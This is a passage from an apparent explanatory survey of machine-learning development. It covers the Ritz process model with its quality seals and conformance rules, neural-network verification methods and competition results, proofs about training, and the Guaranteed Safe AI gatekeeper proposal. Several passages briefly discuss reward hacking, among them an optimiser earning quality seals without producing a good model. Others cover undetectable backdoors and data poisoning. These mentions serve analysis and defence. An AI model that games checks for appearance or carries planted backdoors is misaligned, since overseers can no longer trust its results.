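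Faking causes a problem for learned systems that it does not cause for ordinary programs. The number of drafts has no bearing on whether conventional code is right, but the number of discarded attempts affects how much a learned model's final test score is worth. Suppose a detector finds 98.5% of pedestrians in the long run and the test set contains 1,000 of them. It has about a 12% chance of missing ten or fewer by luck and so appearing to reach a recall of 0.99. If a team trains 20 equally good detectors whose errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one appears to reach 0.99 is about 92%. A document that describes only the successful attempt would make a lucky result look like a better detector. Parnas and Clements would keep a record of every alternative they rejected, with the reasons, and in machine learning that record is part of the evidence for how well the model works.

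### Workflow models for machine learning

Ritz and colleagues compare their proposal with two existing process models for machine learning. MLOps extends DevOps, a way of working in which developers release software in short cycles and learn from how it runs. MLOps adds data management and modelling to software development and operation, with feedback between all four. CRISP-ML(Q) has six phases, from defining the scope of a project to maintaining the finished application. It describes the difficulties of each phase as risks and adds technical tasks for quality assurance. It emphasises maintenance because a model's performance can decline as conditions change.

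Ritz and colleagues found that both lacked a precise view of the dependencies between activities and artifacts. An arrow from "data management" to "modelling" shows that data management usually comes first, but not whether a team has to repeat its tests after replacing a tenth of the images.

They also draw on research into self-adaptive systems, which change their own components or structure while in use. A system that automatically retrains its model on new data and installs the result is one example. A European project called ASCENS produced a life cycle for such systems, the Ensemble Development Life Cycle, in which both developers and the system make changes and each feedback cycle has its own states. Ritz and colleagues consider it flexible but object that it gives no clear order of tasks and only loosely defines where human development and self-adaptation meet. Several of them had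 also worked on "scenario coevolution", which holds that the tests must adapt along with the system because a fixed set of tests becomes inadequate as the system keeps learning.

### Four phases and their quality seals

The process model that Ritz and colleagues propose has four phases. In three of them, a different statement of what people want applies.

| Phase | Statement that applies | Main activities | Result |
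|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | None yet | Analyse the use case | Development specification, in ordinary language |
| Development | Development specification | Select data, define the training target, define the model, choose the loss and other settings, train, test, validate | Factory quality seal |
| Deployment | On-site contract | Define targets for the customer's site, adapt the model to it, check the adapted model | On-site quality seal |
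| Operations | Service-level agreement | Define targets for production, monitor the model | Measurements that can prompt retraining |

A quality seal is an artifact recording that a model has passed a particular check. The factory seal means the trained model met the development specification on validation data, under controlled and perhaps simulated conditions. The on-site seal means the adapted model met the customer's contract on the customer's data. A model could receive the factory seal but not the on-site seal, for example if the customer's cameras sit lower on the car than those in the simulator.

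Within the development phase, Ritz and colleagues insist on keeping the specification, the training target and the loss separate. This separation exposes reward hacking, and they expect it to also prevent misunderstandings between business analysts, who write the specification, and machine learning specialists, who work with the training target and the loss. It also lets a team build a curriculum into the process, beginning with a training target that covers part of the specification, such as adults in daylight, and widening it each time the model succeeds.

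If a statement is vague, the seal based on it is vague too. SMIRK's detector, for example, would earn a factory seal for "above 0.99" only if the specification were limited to pedestrians within 80 metres. Ritz and colleagues also leave open whether anyone can write the first specification so that a model that meets it will also meet the later contract and service-level agreement.

### The formal model

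Ritz and colleagues formalise the diagram of the four phases by treating every activity and artifact in it as an element of a set E. For an element e, pre(e) is the set of its prerequisites, and post(e) is the set of elements that have e as a prerequisite. These sets make up the process, written 𝔇. A particular run through the process is an instance, written 𝒟. Osterweil illustrates the same distinction with a recipe (the process) and a dinner (the instance).

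Time in an instance is a sequence of numbered steps. At each step t, every element is in one state:

𝒟⁽ᵗ⁾(e) ∈ {inactive, active, done}

An activity is active while people or scripts are carrying it out, and an artifact is active while some activity is using it. Every element starts inactive, and the following rules apply from then on.

- Activation: if every prerequisite of e is active at step t, then e may become active at step t + 1.
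- Completion: after at least one step as active, an element may become done.
- Redoing work: an element that is active or done may switch to active or inactive, as long as every element in post(e) also switches to active or inactive.
- Invariant: no element may be active unless each of its prerequisites is active or done.

An instance conforms to the process, written 𝔇 ⊨ 𝒟, if it obeys these rules at every step.

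The rules permit changes but never require them, which comes close to what Cugola and Ghezzi wanted. A team can overlap activities, wait, or go back as often as it likes. But a team either conforms or doesn't, and the model cannot record that it broke a rule for a good reason. The rules also do less than Osterweil had in mind. Cass and Osterweil (2002), in *Programming Rework in Software Processes*, argued that automated support requires a language precise enough to execute a process, whereas these rules only determine which next steps are allowed.

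### A worked run

A cut-down version of the pedestrian project shows how the rules work. It has seven elements and leaves out the definition of the training target, the choice of architecture and the training settings.

| Element | Kind | Prerequisites |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Artifact | None |
| Data selection | Activity | Specification |
| Data set | Artifact | Data selection |
| Training | Activity | Data set |
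| Model | Artifact | Training |
| Testing | Activity | Model, data set |
| Test verdict | Artifact | Testing |

In the next table, a dash means inactive, A means active and D means done. The columns are the steps.

| Element | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | – | A | D | D | D | D | D | D | D | D | D | D | D | D | D |
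| Data selection | – | – | A | D | D | D | D | D | A | D | D | D | D | D | D |
| Data set | – | – | – | A | A | A | A | D | – | A | A | A | A | D | D |
| Training | – | – | – | – | A | D | D | D | – | – | A | D | D | D | D |
| Model | – | – | – | – | – | A | A | D | – | – | – | A | A | D | D |
| Testing | – | – | – | – | – | – | A | D | – | – | – | – | A | D | D |
| Test verdict | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | A | – | – | – | – | – | A | D |

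The first attempt runs from step 1 to step 7. Suppose the verdict at step 7 is that the detector finds too few partly hidden pedestrians. The team decides to add images of them, so data selection returns from done to active at step 8. The data set depends on data selection, so it must become inactive, followed by training and testing, and then the model and the verdict. Only the specification is unaffected, because it does not depend on the data. In this conforming run, the team rebuilds the rest from step 9 onwards and finishes with a second verdict at step 14.

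Suppose some weeks later the team obtains photographs of wheelchair users and reopens data selection again. The table compares what the rules allow at step 15 with a shortcut they forbid.

| Element | Step 14 | Step 15, allowed | Step 15, forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | D | D | D |
| Data selection | D | A | A |
| Data set | D | – | – |
| Training | D | – | – |
| Model | D | – | – |
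| Testing | D | – | D |
| Test verdict | D | – | D |

In the last column, the team withdraws the data set and the model but keeps the old verdict. By step 18 it could have a new model with the old model's test result. The invariant does not detect this error because it applies only to active elements, and testing is already done. The rule for redoing work does detect it, because the data set has changed state and testing, which depends on it, has not. A script could check for this violation without opening any images. This mistake is easy to make under time pressure, and preventing it is probably the most useful thing the formal model can do.

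### An error in the activation rule

The activation rule as printed does not match the invariant. The rule requires every prerequisite to be active before an element can start, but the invariant allows an element to remain active when its prerequisites are either active or done. The run in the table happens to satisfy both, because each element first starts while its prerequisites are still active, and data selection restarts at step 8 under the rule for redoing work.

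If a team completes the specification at step 2 and waits until step 3 to select data, the rule as printed forbids data selection from starting because the specification is no longer active. The team would have to reopen the finished document to proceed. A checking tool built on this formula would reject the most orderly projects, including those that follow Ritz and colleagues' own advice to finish the use case analysis before choosing data.

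They explain that they only need prerequisites to be "active and not done", because artifacts go on changing while activities use them. They probably meant that active is sufficient, not that done is unacceptable. The condition for starting e would then be

𝒟⁽ᵗ⁾(e′) ∈ {active, done} for every e′ in pre(e)

which agrees with the invariant. The repair is easy, and a reader can find the fault only because the rule is a formula. As Osterweil predicted for process programs, writing a process down precisely exposes the errors in the description.

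Letting artifacts change while in use creates another gap, which the repair does not close. In the worked run, the data set is active from step 9 to step 12. If a developer deletes 200 difficult images at step 11, after training and before testing, no element changes state and the run still conforms. This is because the model records whether a data set is in use, but not what it contains. A project could treat every version of the data set as a separate element, but its process model would soon become much larger.

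### Eventually and always

Conformance covers only the rules that every run must obey. For further requirements, Ritz and colleagues propose linear temporal logic, which adds operators to ordinary logic for describing a sequence of states. The two most useful operators are F ("eventually") and G ("always"). If p is a statement about a single step, F p means that p holds now or at some later step, and G p means that p holds now and at every later step.

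For the worked run,

F (test verdict = done)

is true, because the verdict is done at step 14. The formula

G (testing = active → model ≠ inactive)

is also true. It requires that a model exist whenever testing is under way, and testing is active only at steps 6 and 12. The operators can be combined. In the formula

G (data set = inactive → F (test verdict = done))

every withdrawal of the data must lead in the end to a finished verdict. This, too, holds for the run in the table, which withdraws the data at step 8 and finishes its verdict at step 14. But the forbidden shortcut would also satisfy it, since the old verdict is still marked as done at step 15. Formulas like these therefore add to the rule for redoing work and cannot replace it.

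A single bad step permanently refutes an "always" statement, but no unfinished run can refute an "eventually" statement, because the verdict may still come. A manager who wants to hold a team to an "eventually" statement therefore needs a deadline. Ritz and colleagues suggest requiring that a factory quality seal be done before t = 100. The steps have no fixed length, so the project would still have to decide how long a step lasts.

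Another of their examples is the statement that, across many projects, development succeeded whenever the team began defining the training target after it began selecting data. A company with enough recorded runs could look for such patterns. They would be correlations, and teams that work in that order might also be more experienced.

### Identical traces, different models

Two projects can have the same trace, the table of states over time, and still produce different models. Suppose two teams use the same images, code and settings and take every step at the same time, but one uses random seed 11 and the other uses 12. The parameters of their detectors will generally differ. Both detectors might reach an overall recall of 0.991, while the first finds 90% of partly hidden pedestrians and the second only 78%. Both traces would still show the model as active at step 5 and done at step 7.

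Such a difference can appear in the formal model only through the contents of artifacts. Ritz and colleagues treat a test result as a logical statement, such as that a model with certain settings met a certain requirement on certain data. If the testers in the example measured partly hidden pedestrians separately, their verdicts would contain different statements, and a constraint could refer to them. If they measured only overall recall, the verdicts would match and the formal model would not show the difference. The states in the table do not explain even the decision to go back at step 8, since "done" means only that a verdict exists, whether the model passed or failed.

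Even with the seed recorded as an artifact, nobody would know beforehand which seed gives the better detector, or that partly hidden pedestrians are the group to measure. An emergent property can be added to the formal model only after someone has thought of a test for it, so the process modellers depend on the experimenters for their most important entries.

Ritz and colleagues hope to narrow this gap with requirements on the process that amount to guarantees about the product. Their example is a factory quality seal certifying that the model "has been trained successfully at least 3 times in a row with unchanged parameters". (The parameters here must be the settings that people choose, since training changes the others.) The seal addresses chance if the seed changes each time, but three successes are weak evidence. If 30% of seeds led to a bad model, the procedure would still earn the seal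 about a third of the time. At 95% confidence, three successes rule out only failure rates above 63%. Ruling out rates above 10% would take 29 successes in a row.

The process record behind the repeated-training seal is evidence about a model because each of its three entries contains a measurement of something that training produced. Another example from Ritz and colleagues would certify that at least two developers with ten years' combined experience selected the data. This may well make good data more likely, but it includes no measurement of the data or the model. Ritz and colleagues defend such requirements by comparing machine learning with engineering disciplines that have never been able to rely on formal proofs or extensive testing. Their process model cannot yet express the experience requirement because it has no roles for people.

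### An incomplete trial and an untested assumption

The practical support for the process model comes from a single earlier project by some of the same researchers. They trained a group of cooperating agents by reinforcement learning and added the specification to the reward in stages, first what the agents had to accomplish and then how they had to behave while doing it. These agents learned to satisfy the whole specification, while those trained with simpler methods satisfied only one part or the other. In the process model's terms, the project had one feedback loop that adjusted the training target and another that adjusted the reward. A further loop could change the simulated environment, for instance by starting with a few agents and adding more as they improved.

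This shows that the process model can describe a real project, but not that it would have improved one. Ritz and colleagues point out that the model naturally fits this project, because they developed it from this and similar projects. They compared ways of setting the reward, not projects that followed the formal rules with projects that did not. The project also ended in simulation. Nobody had built the physical system, so the on-site contract, the on-site seal and the monitoring phase were not tested. The process model also leaves out most data management, where the earlier examples of the wheelchair users and cylinders suggest that many properties originate.

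A larger gap, which the authors acknowledge, is that in 2022 they had not tested their "key assumption" that validating the process leads to better software. Software engineers have long made this assumption, and Cugola and Ghezzi had already noted that nobody had proved it for companies with certified processes. A direct test would give comparable teams the same task, have only some check their runs against the rules, and measure all the teams' models on new data.

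The assumption matters more because Ritz and colleagues eventually want computers to design the process. They propose treating development itself as an optimisation problem, in which an algorithm decides when to retrain, which loop to take and what to adjust, and the formal rules are used to check the resulting processes. A human team that follows every rule and still produces a poor detector may notice that something is wrong, but an algorithm rewarded for collecting quality seals has no incentive to check anything else. It could engage in reward hacking by earning the seals without producing a good model.

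## The formal methods view that properties can be specified and proved

A project can follow every rule of a process model and still produce a detector that misses people. Formal methods researchers try to address this by proving properties of the detector itself. Such a proof can cover every image in a region of the input space, including images that no camera has ever taken. However, someone must first state the property mathematically, and the proof does not cover anything they leave out.

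### Five challenges for verified AI

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017; first published in 2016) sets out a programme for such proofs. A verification tool needs a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property to check. It reports whether the property holds and, if it doesn't, usually gives a counterexample. Engineers can supply all three inputs for a device driver, but Seshia and colleagues identified five difficulties for a car with a learned pedestrian detector and proposed a principle for addressing each.

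| Challenge | Why a self-driving car makes it hard | Principle |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling the environment | Nobody can list everything that matters in rush-hour traffic | Find the assumptions that the system depends on, monitor them in use, and gather data actively |
| Writing a specification | Nobody can define what a human looks like in an image | Specify the behaviour of the whole system, and use measures of degree as well as yes-or-no properties |
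| Modelling a system that learns | The network is very large and may keep changing | Replace it with simpler abstractions, and make it give explanations |
| Building efficient tools for training, testing and verification | Test data must be realistic, and much of the behaviour is probabilistic | Generate data at random within formal constraints, and verify quantities |
| Designing systems that are correct by construction | Theories for combining components do not cover learned ones | Synthesise components from examples and a specification, and combine checks before release with checks in use |

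The principle for specifications changes the problem instead of solving it, as Seshia and colleagues admit. Engineers do not have to define a pedestrian if they can require the whole car to keep a minimum distance from any object while it moves. This property is easy to write, but it is a requirement in Jackson's sense because it is about cars and people on a street. A proof of it has to connect those people to the pixels that the camera records. That connection belongs to the environment model, so much of the difficulty has moved from the second row of the table to the first.

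The first principle is to make assumptions about the environment explicit. Suppose a car travelling at 16 metres per second can slow down by 8 metres per second every second, so it needs 2 seconds and 16 metres to stop. A pedestrian running towards it at 3 metres per second covers 6 metres in those 2 seconds, so the car will hit them unless they are at least 22 metres away when it starts to brake. Nobody can prove that this car never hits anyone, but they might prove that it never does so as long as it detects every runner from 22 metres or more. The car could slow down wherever parked vans might hide someone closer. One of the pedestrians that SMIRK hit had been running towards it from 20 metres away.

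By 2022, Seshia and colleagues had expanded the five principles to fifteen and put more emphasis on protection after release. One method is to pair a learned component that nobody can verify with a simple, verified backup that takes over when a monitor detects trouble.

### Bounding a very small network

Most researchers who verify neural networks work on a narrower problem than the whole car. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives its usual form. Write f for the trained network, X for a region of possible inputs and U for the outputs that count as unsafe. The verifier tries to show that

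f(x) ∉ U for every x in X

X might contain every image whose pixels each differ from the matching pixel in a certain photograph by at most 2 brightness levels out of 255. U might contain every score too low for the detector to report a pedestrian. The parameters of f stay fixed.

A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to show how verifiers work. Each neuron applies the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. The inputs x₁ and x₂ can each take any value from 0 to 1.

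h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose that any output above 1.5 is unsafe. The simplest way to check the network is to pass intervals through it instead of numbers. Since x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2. This bound is sound, because y can never exceed it, but it is too loose to show whether y can exceed 1.5. The true maximum is 1. The interval method overestimates it because it treats the two neurons separately. They cannot both equal 1 at once, since h₁ equals 1 only if x₂ is 0, and h₂ equals 1 only if x₂ is 1.

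The verifier can get a tighter bound by splitting the region. If x₂ is between 0 and 0.5, h₁ is still at most 1, but h₂ is at most 0.5. If x₂ is between 0.5 and 1, h₁ is at most 0.5 and h₂ is at most 1. In both halves y is at most 1.5, and since the halves together cover every input, the network is safe. In this method, called branch-and-bound, the verifier computes a bound, and wherever the bound is too loose, it divides the problem and bounds each piece again.

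With k equal slices of x₂, the same calculation gives an upper bound on y of 1 + 1/k. Proving that y never exceeds 1.1 takes ten slices, and no finite number of slices proves that it never exceeds 1. The strongest current tools improve on this method in two ways.

One improvement is to bound each neuron with a straight line instead of a constant. For any z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2. Adding these lines for the two neurons gives

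y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₁ + x₂)/2 = x₁ + 0.5

The x₂ terms cancel, which the intervals could not show, and the bound is 1.5 without any splitting.

The other improvement is to split on whether each neuron is zero or positive, which proves the exact maximum of 1 in three cases. If h₁ is 0, y equals h₂, which is at most 1. If h₁ is positive and h₂ is 0, y is x₁ − x₂, which is also at most 1. If both are positive, y is 2x₁ − 1, which is also at most 1.

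| Method | Proven upper limit on y |
|---|---|
| Intervals, whole region | 2 |
| Intervals, x₂ split into two halves | 1.5 |
| Intervals, x₂ split into ten slices | 1.1 |
| Straight-line bounds, whole region | 1.5 |
| Splitting on whether each neuron is zero | 1 (exact) |

A method is incomplete if it sometimes fails to prove a true property. For example, y always stays below 1.2, but the first method in the table cannot prove this and returns "unknown". That result does not mean the network is unsafe, and a tool that treated it as a warning would raise a false alarm. A tool can disprove the claim that y always stays below 0.9 by finding the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, where y is 1.

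### What verifiers can prove today

Researchers compare their verification tools every year on shared problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports the results from July 2026. The main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with branch-and-bound on graphics processors. It settled 94% of the problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry that computes bounds without splitting, produced 544 proofs, so splitting accounts for much of the winner's lead.

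The next table gives α,β-CROWN's results on some of the problem sets.

| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | The drone remains stable | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers for chatbots | 4,000 | Rewordings of a sentence keep its class | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Turn advice follows set rules | 139 | 47 | 0 |
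| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Slight pixel changes do not alter the class | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | Slight pixel changes do not alter the class | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Slight pixel changes do not alter the class | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Changes to some or all pixels do not alter the class | 18 | 0 | 0 |

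The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The tool proved all 18 properties of a network with 138 million parameters, though some of them allowed only a single pixel to change. It left 77 of 200 properties unsettled for transformers less than a thousandth of that size, but the designers of the transformer problems had removed the easy ones. The size of the input region also matters. Urban and Miné describe a fairness checker that could take a few days to cover all the inputs of a network with 20 hidden neurons, but took only about three hours to cover a fraction of the inputs of one with 1,280.

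The problem set closest to SMIRK's detector used a cut-down version of YOLOv2, an older design from the same family as that detector. The property to be proved was that at least one box in the output would still identify the same object after any small change to the pixels. The winning tool proved 66 of the 72 cases. Each proof covers only small changes to one photograph, so it would not show that the detector finds the same pedestrian from a different angle.

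Some researchers get around this by attaching an image generator to the front of the network. In one problem set, the generator draws a road scene from a chosen distance to the vehicle ahead and four numbers that control the surroundings. A second network then estimates the distance from the picture. Each region to verify has five dimensions instead of thousands, and an engineer can understand it as every scene with a vehicle at about a given distance. The best tools proved the property for 8 of the 21 regions and refuted it for 12. These proofs apply only to pictures the generator can draw, and only measurement can show whether a real camera could produce others.

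The verifiers themselves have bugs. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one wrong verdict or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Even the winner did so once, on a set of problems designed to expose unsound tools. For the vision transformers, ACT reported proofs for all 200 properties, including the 77 the winner could not settle. ACT may be better at this kind of network, but the designers had already removed the images with known counterexamples, so there was little chance of catching a false proof.

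Rounding is another source of doubt, because many tools analyse networks as if they used exact real numbers, while computers run them with rounded ones. Ladner and colleagues therefore want verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check. The need for such proofs is growing now that AI can write verifiers. Two researchers had an AI coding agent write most of Vibecheck in two months, and it came second, settling 3,108 problems with no wrong verdicts.

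### What Rice's theorem rules out

In the 1950s, Henry Rice proved that no program can decide correctly, for every possible program, whether that program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. People sometimes cite this theorem to argue that verifying AI is impossible in principle. Urban and Miné explain that, because of the theorem, every verification tool must rely on human help, handle only some programs, or sometimes fail to prove a true property.

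Verifying a fixed network on bounded inputs falls under the second option. An ordinary feed-forward network has no loops, so it performs a known number of operations on any input. Each ReLU neuron outputs either zero or a positive number, so a network with n of them has at most 2ⁿ patterns of zero and positive neurons. Within one pattern, the output is a linear function of the input, and a standard algorithm can find its maximum. Checking every pattern therefore always gives the right answer eventually. The small network above had four patterns, one of which never raises y above 0. Rice's theorem rules out a method that works on all programs, but it doesn't prevent people from proving that a particular program is correct.

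Computational complexity is a more relevant concern. Each of the ACAS Xu networks has 300 neurons, so it has up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10⁹⁰. Branch-and-bound avoids nearly all of them in practice, but *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* cites a 2017 proof that verification is NP-hard. A method that was fast on every network could therefore be used to solve a large class of well-known problems quickly. Nobody has found a fast method for these problems, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

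One problem set in the competition shows why verification is NP-hard. Its designer took logical formulas with up to 100 yes-or-no variables and turned each into a ReLU network whose output can reach 1 only if some assignment of the variables makes the formula true. Verifying the network therefore also settles whether the formula can be true. Four tools solved all 100 of these problems, so NP-hardness does not make every case difficult. But any given tool will fail on some networks, and nobody can guarantee in advance that it will finish within a set time.

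The main obstacle to verifying language models is the number of possible inputs. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, which allows around 10⁹⁴ different prompts of 20 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that a sound verifier that treats the model as a black box may have to try every prompt. Bounds on how much each layer can magnify a difference between inputs can become too loose to help, because they multiply across layers. If each of 50 layers could double a difference, the overall bound would allow a factor of about 10¹⁵. The paper concludes that verifiers need sets of prompts with a structure they can exploit, such as all prompts that fit a given grammar.

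Verifiers that look inside the model avoid the black-box limit, but they have made little progress on language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves bounds on attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens, in the first two layers of GPT-2. The proofs cover inputs close to five sample texts for each layer. This version of GPT-2 has 12 layers and 124 million parameters, and GPT-3 is about 1,400 times larger.

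### Proofs about training

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant flaws that nobody can find efficiently in the finished model. This is a reason to prove facts about training as well. The few proofs about training that Urban and Miné found in 2021 were all meant to make models robust to small changes in their inputs. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out proofs about training either, because training on a fixed data set for a fixed number of steps always ends. Researchers have made progress on four kinds of guarantee, which differ in what a developer can conclude from them.

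The first concerns the training program. If the code computes the gradient wrongly, the optimiser steps in the wrong direction, but the only symptom may be a disappointing model, which developers tend to blame on noisy data or a poor architecture. Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017), in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, wrote a training system called Certigrad in Lean, a proof assistant. Proof assistants let people write programs, theorems and proofs in one language, and a small trusted program checks every step.

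Their introductory example shows how a proof exposes a bug. The function log(1 + eˣ) has the gradient eˣ/(1 + eˣ), but suppose a programmer writes 1/(1 + eˣ). When they try to prove the code correct, Lean reduces the task to showing that

1/(1 + eˣ) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ)

This is false, and the right-hand side is the formula that the programmer should have used. Certigrad's main theorem covers networks that make random choices as they run. For these, the program can only estimate the gradient from samples. Selsam and colleagues proved that the estimates are right on average:

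E[computed gradient] = ∇E[loss]

The system trained a small model of handwritten digits about as well as the standard software TensorFlow did. The theorem is about exact real numbers, but the computer rounds them, and the proof relies on an outside library to multiply matrices correctly.

*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to modern components, including the attention used in GPT-style models. It proves that the gradient calculation is correct for any network built from supported operations whose individual derivatives are correct. Verifiers can then use the same definition of the network as the training program, which avoids conversions between file formats that can change how the network behaves. The proof does not cover the fast code for graphics processors. Neither system guarantees anything about the trained model's behaviour, so a correct gradient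 would not have prevented SMIRK's confusion between people and cylinders.

Certified training, the subject of the work that Urban and Miné did find, aims at behaviour. Ordinary training reduces the loss on each image xᵢ with label yᵢ. Robust training tries to reduce the worst loss anywhere in a region Xᵢ around the image:

minimise over θ the average of max ℓ(f_θ(x), yᵢ), with x ranging over Xᵢ

Finding the exact maximum loss at every training step would take too long. Adversarial training searches for a bad input nearby and trains on that. This gives a lower limit on the maximum loss, because a worse input may exist. Certified training uses an upper limit, computed with bounds like those for the small network above. If the upper limit is low enough, no input in the region can change the answer. Certified training also produces parameters for which the bounds are tight, so the finished model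 is easier to verify.

This robustness comes with lower accuracy. Ladner and colleagues give results for six networks that one of the competition's organisers trained with recent methods. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, one network classified 83.5% of test images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, the answer was correct and a verifier proved that it would stay the same if every pixel changed by up to 2 levels out of 255. The corresponding network for changes of up to 8 levels classified 57.2% correctly, and 35.5% were both correct and proved stable. About 5% of the 60,000 verification attempts across the six networks reached the 1,000-second limit without an answer. These figures come from simple pictures, and the guarantee holds only for an image that someone has put through the verifier.

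Bounds on corrupted data address a different worry, that a few bad examples might have changed the result. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) limits their effect by training a separate model on each of many groups of images and letting the models vote. A fixed rule that depends only on the image assigns each training image to one group, so one mislabelled image can change at most one vote. Suppose 101 models vote 60 to 41 that a picture contains a pedestrian. Nine mislabelled images could reduce the result to 51 to 50, which would leave the answer unchanged. The proof covers any choice of nine images and any wrong labels, and it requires no retraining.

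With this method, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the answers for at least half of the CIFAR-10 test images against nine inserted training images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so nine is fewer than one in 5,000. For handwritten digits, they could guarantee at least half of the answers against over 500 inserted images. The guarantee is relative to the data that the developers started with. If that data contains no wheelchair users, all 101 models may miss them. Each model also learns from only a small share of the images, which lowers its accuracy.

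Sosnin and colleagues (2024) instead track a single model in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*. They compute a region that must contain all the parameters training could have reached if someone had altered a limited part of the data. This applies the interval method to the parameters, and it has the same weakness, since the bounds tend to loosen with each training step.

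The last kind of guarantee is for outsiders. A regulator may want to know that a company trained its model on the data it declared, while the company wants to keep both data and model secret. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The company first publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of its data, so that it cannot later change the data unnoticed. It then proves that running the stated algorithm on this data produces the final parameters.

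Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, did this for an image classifier with 10 million parameters. Checking the proof took a fraction of a second, but producing it took about 15 minutes per training step. SMIRK's detector is of similar size and went through roughly 140,000 steps, so proving its training at that speed would take about four years.

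Even if this kind of proof were fast, a company could train several times, discard most of the attempts, and give the regulator a valid proof of its luckiest run. The regulator would have to require the company to commit to a seed before training begins. The proof also doesn't show that the declared data was good.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Seshia, 2024) combines several of these ideas in a framework with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof can set an upper limit on the probability of harm, so the world model may include chance and uncertainty.

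In Jackson's terms, the world model is E, and the safety specification is closer to a requirement than to a specification, because it describes conditions in the world. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want a proof that people stay safe, which is far more ambitious than the verification competition's proofs that a network's outputs stay within limits.

They also hope to use powerful AI to do much of the work. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but a short program can check one, whether a mathematician or an untrusted AI system wrote it. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds research, launched a programme called Safeguarded AI on this basis, with Dalrymple as its director and a budget of £59 million. Under ARIA's 2024 plan, some teams would develop languages for world models and specifications, others would train AI to write the models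 and proofs, and a third group would try the results in areas such as electricity grids. The intended product was a "gatekeeper", a verified system that would check another AI system's proposed actions before allowing them.

Critics, including Dickson (2024) in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, object that nobody can write the world model or the specification. A proof about symbols applies to the world only as far as the symbols describe it accurately. Engineers have good equations for a braking car but nothing comparable for how a new molecule will act in a human body, or how a population will respond to a piece of advice, and these are the cases where people most fear advanced AI. Specifications have a similar problem. "Do not cause harm" is not a mathematical statement, and any precise substitute may leave out something that people turn out to care about.

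The sentence classifiers in the competition show how hard it can be to write even a modest specification. Their designers wanted to verify that a chatbot recognises when a user is asking whether it is human, however the question is phrased. Nobody can define all the ways to ask, so they generated rewordings, converted each into 30 numbers and took the smallest box containing all the resulting points. The box surely leaves out some natural phrasings, and it probably contains points that match no sentence. Verifiers refuted 662 of the 1,080 properties across these classifiers and similar ones for medical questions, but some of the counterexamples may not correspond to anything a user could type.

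One reply from defenders of the framework is that the world model can be cautious instead of complete. If engineers do not know how fast a pedestrian will run, they can allow any speed up to that of the fastest sprinter, and a proof that covers all those speeds also covers the true one. This works when the uncertainty is narrow, but Seshia and colleagues themselves warn that in traffic, where other road users might do almost anything, a cautious model produces so many false alarms that verification becomes useless. To keep the car safe, a gatekeeper built on such a model would almost never let it move.

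Another reply is to begin where good models exist. ACAS Xu has five inputs, which describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, and its ten properties are easy to state. Controllers for drones and electricity grids are also feasible targets. This reply is convincing, but it gives up the claim to generality. Results for aircraft controllers are weak evidence of whether the framework could cover an AI assistant that answers questions on any subject.

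A third reply is that AI will help people write the models and specifications as well as the proofs. Some help seems likely, given how quickly an AI coding agent produced a competitive verifier. But a program cannot mechanically check that a world model matches the world, as it can check a proof. People would still have to compare the model's predictions with observations, as the experimental view recommends.

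The objection also leaves out the main advantage of proofs over tests for emergent properties. Testers have to guess what a model might have learned before they can look for it. A proof that limits a system's actions covers every cause of a forbidden action, including causes nobody has thought of. Suppose engineers prove that a car never accelerates while its radar reports an object within ten metres. The proof holds whether the camera model has learned to recognise legs, shadows or something that has no name. It needs no definition of a pedestrian, and retraining the camera model does not invalidate it if the rule is in separate, ordinary code.

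Such rules can forbid only actions that engineers can describe. They work well for preventing a car from speeding up at the wrong moment, but they cannot make it brake for a person whom neither its camera nor its radar has detected. For detection, engineers still depend on what the detector learned.

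## The learning-theory view that training follows mathematical laws

Learning theorists hope to calculate in advance what a detector will learn. They want equations that predict measurable quantities, such as the loss after a given number of training steps, and check the predictions by experiment.

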